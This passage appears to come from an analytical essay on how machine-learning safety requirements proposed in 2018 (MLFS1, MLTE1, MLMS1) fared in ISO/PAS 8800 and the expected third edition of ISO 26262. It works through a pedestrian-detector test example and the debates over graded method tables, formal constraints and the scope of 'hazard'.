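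MLFS1 required more than anyone could deliver for a deep network, and it was unclear about context. Salay and Czarnecki suggested, as an example of a partial specification, that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road. Being near a road doesn't make an object a person, so a detector that had learned the same rule from data would arguably have violated MLFS1.

### Why a test passed

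Hawkins restates the pass and fail criteria for each test, but no duty to find out why a particular test passed or failed. For failed tests, much of MLTE1 remains in another form. Developers must report where the AI system does not meet its requirements, and in Hawkins's example they analyse which conditions trigger its known weaknesses. Clause 13 also has a subsection on what ISO calls "safety analysis based on the results of testing". This work concerns the circumstances of a failure more than the model's reasoning, but it can lead to the same remedy.

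Passed tests are the larger gap. Consider a detector that relies on zebra crossings and finds 99 percent of the pedestrians on them but only 60 percent of those elsewhere. If 95 percent of the pedestrians in the test set are on crossings, its overall detection rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.60 \approx 0.97$$

and it passes a test that requires 97 percent. On roads where half the pedestrians are elsewhere, it finds only about 80 percent. Separate results for the two groups would expose the weakness, but only if someone had thought to record where each pedestrian was. An analysis of the detector's reasons might expose it without that foresight.

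The argument for dropping the duty is practical. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged that MLTE1 "relies on a degree of interpretability", and without MLMS1 developers no longer have to seek that interpretability, so MLTE1 would have been hard to keep on its own.

### Formal constraints on every output

Hawkins's requirements for the stop sign model concern average performance, whereas the partial specifications of 2018 had to hold for every input. One of his requirements is close to an invariant, because the detector must keep its required score under stated levels of rain, fog, glare and other conditions. The developers test this with DeepCert, which provides evidence from both tests and formal verification. Developers can therefore still use formal methods, but neither Hawkins nor the freely available ISO text requires formal constraints.

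There were good reasons not to require such constraints. They rarely hold without exception. 6.4.1ML required the strongest one, but no team could prove it had found it, since someone might always think of a stronger one.

A limit on average performance doesn't show whether the detector's current output is right, whereas software can check a formal constraint while the car is driving. If the detector reports a stop sign four metres wide, that output is wrong, however good the detector's average performance is. Under clause 10, a team can still add such a check as a measure against remaining errors, but it can also choose a different measure.

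### Graded methods for learning

Graded methods are the proposal that ISO came closest to rejecting outright. Part 6 of ISO 26262 consists largely of detailed process requirements, and ISO states in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that it is "not possible" to give such requirements for AI.

Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report did not supply graded methods for learning either. It kept the graded tables for the methods that still worked, but its new requirements have no grades. MLTE1, for example, would have applied equally at ASIL A and ASIL D. Grading the methods would have meant specifying, for instance, that explanations of single predictions are recommended at ASIL B and highly recommended at ASIL D, and the report offered no evidence for such grades.

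The adaptation of Part 6 remains in Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800. In the final draft, ISO titled one subsection "ISO 26262-6:2018 Tailoring for ML", which fairly describes what Salay and Czarnecki had done. But the published annex is informative and only seven pages long. In Hawkins's restatement, even the test methods that clause 12 borrows from Part 6 appear without their grades.

The best argument for leaving out a table is that if ISO had listed neuron coverage in one in 2018, developers might still be measuring it to satisfy assessors, although later experiments gave it little support. David Ward, head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, complained of "tick box" mentalities among users of ISO 26262 even for ordinary software (Ward (2024), in *Developments in ISO 26262*).

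But the tables gave developers and assessors a common scale for how much more work ASIL D needs than ASIL A. Hawkins's text does not assign the stop sign detector an ASIL. Without graded methods, each team has to propose how much evidence is enough, and a small supplier has no minimum to aim for.

### The meaning of "hazard"

The wider meaning of "hazard" that Salay and colleagues wanted is now in ISO 21448 (SOTIF), but ISO 26262 seems likely to keep the narrow one. Comments on the working draft of its vocabulary, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, closed in March 2026. The draft's scope still covers hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" and includes a note that other safety standards can complement ISO 26262. The scope repeats much of the 2018 edition's wording, so it may not reflect changes in the draft itself, but nothing in it suggests a wider definition.

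Some members of the working group did consider merging ISO 26262 with ISO 21448. Automotive IQ, a conference organiser, advertised a panel in which members would discuss the idea. According to the agenda, the question was "a hot topic for debate" and the separation was causing problems for carmakers and suppliers. The advertisement is weak evidence of what the committee decided, but it suggests the question was still open.

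ISO's practical reason for the separation still stands, but the new AI series may have an odd effect. It treats "AI errors" as a single category, so if a learned detector mistakes a gully cover for a car, the error would probably fall under that series whatever its cause. If a programmed radar braking system made the same mistake, engineers would still have to choose between ISO 26262 and SOTIF.

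### Documented reasons and likely ones

ISO cited the pace of change in AI and its wide range of uses as reasons for not prescribing detailed requirements. The first reason is consistent with the 2018 report, in which Salay and Czarnecki admitted that the content of many of their requirements was still being actively researched. The second is less convincing alone, because Part 6 already applies the same tables to very different kinds of vehicle software. ISO also chose not to detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which left little room for rules on choosing between them.

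These reasons explain the missing method tables, and they partly explain what happened to MLFS1 and MLTE1, which needed better tools for explaining models. They do not explain why MLIN1 is absent, because developers don't need a mature method to ask whether a programmed component would be good enough. Commercial practice is a plausible explanation. Carmakers had built their perception systems on deep networks well before 2024, and the experts who write such standards often come from industry. But this is an inference, and ISO's introduction does not mention it.

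Timing probably favoured a separate document. In January 2024, Ward reported that work on the third edition of ISO 26262 was just starting, with publication likely in the last quarter of 2027. ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024, so developers had guidance about three years earlier than an amended Part 6 could have provided it. Radlak and colleagues had argued in 2019, wrongly, that a new standard would take a long time to negotiate. Their worry that it might contradict the existing standards was better founded, since Ward listed keeping the fast-moving AI standards aligned with ISO 26262 as an open question.

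Working Group 8 is responsible for ISO's revision of Part 6, and DIN lists a separate Working Group 14 for safety and artificial intelligence. This division makes it easy to leave machine learning out of Part 6, although the division may itself result from a decision to exclude it.

Some engineers prefer the separate document on principle. At a European Space Agency conference, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) praised ISO/PAS 8800 because it was not a "patch-like accommodation of AI within a conventional approach". That phrase would describe the amended Part 6 of 2018 fairly well. But the amendment would have had one advantage, because a team whose component is part learned and part programmed could have worked from a single set of software requirements.

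### Would the third edition revive the 2018 approach?

The claim that ISO will adapt Part 6 to machine learning comes from *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post by UL, which sells certification services. UL predicted that the new edition would "tailor application of Part 6 to ML", extend an Annex C on configuration, and include guidelines for handling training data, but it did not cite a committee document.

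The public committee records do not confirm the prediction. ISO's project entry for Part 6 lists little more than the title, the start date and the groups responsible, and the scope of the draft does not mention machine learning. ISO could still adapt individual requirements without changing the scope.

Ward's slides, from the same month as the blog post, suggest instead that the AI standards would stay separate. Ward asked how to *integrate* a recent document on complex pre-existing software into the next edition, but how to keep the AI standards *aligned* with ISO 26262.

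The plan UL described may have ended up in ISO/PAS 8800. Eleven months after UL's post, ISO published that document with an annex analysing the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and the draft's heading for Part 6 used nearly the same words as UL. No public document shows that the committee moved the work there, but such a move would explain why the drafts of ISO 26262 don't mention it.

Even if UL was right, the third edition would revive only part of the 2018 approach. Half of Salay and Czarnecki's work dealt with how existing requirements apply to a learned component, which tailoring covers. The other half proposed new requirements, such as MLIN1 and MLMS1, and UL mentioned none of these.

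Binding rules on learning are more likely to appear in the new AI series, because ISO has left room there for later parts on machine learning. Working Group 14's planned technical report on methods and metrics could supply candidate methods. Someone would have to show that using more of these methods makes a learned component safer before any of them could enter a graded table.
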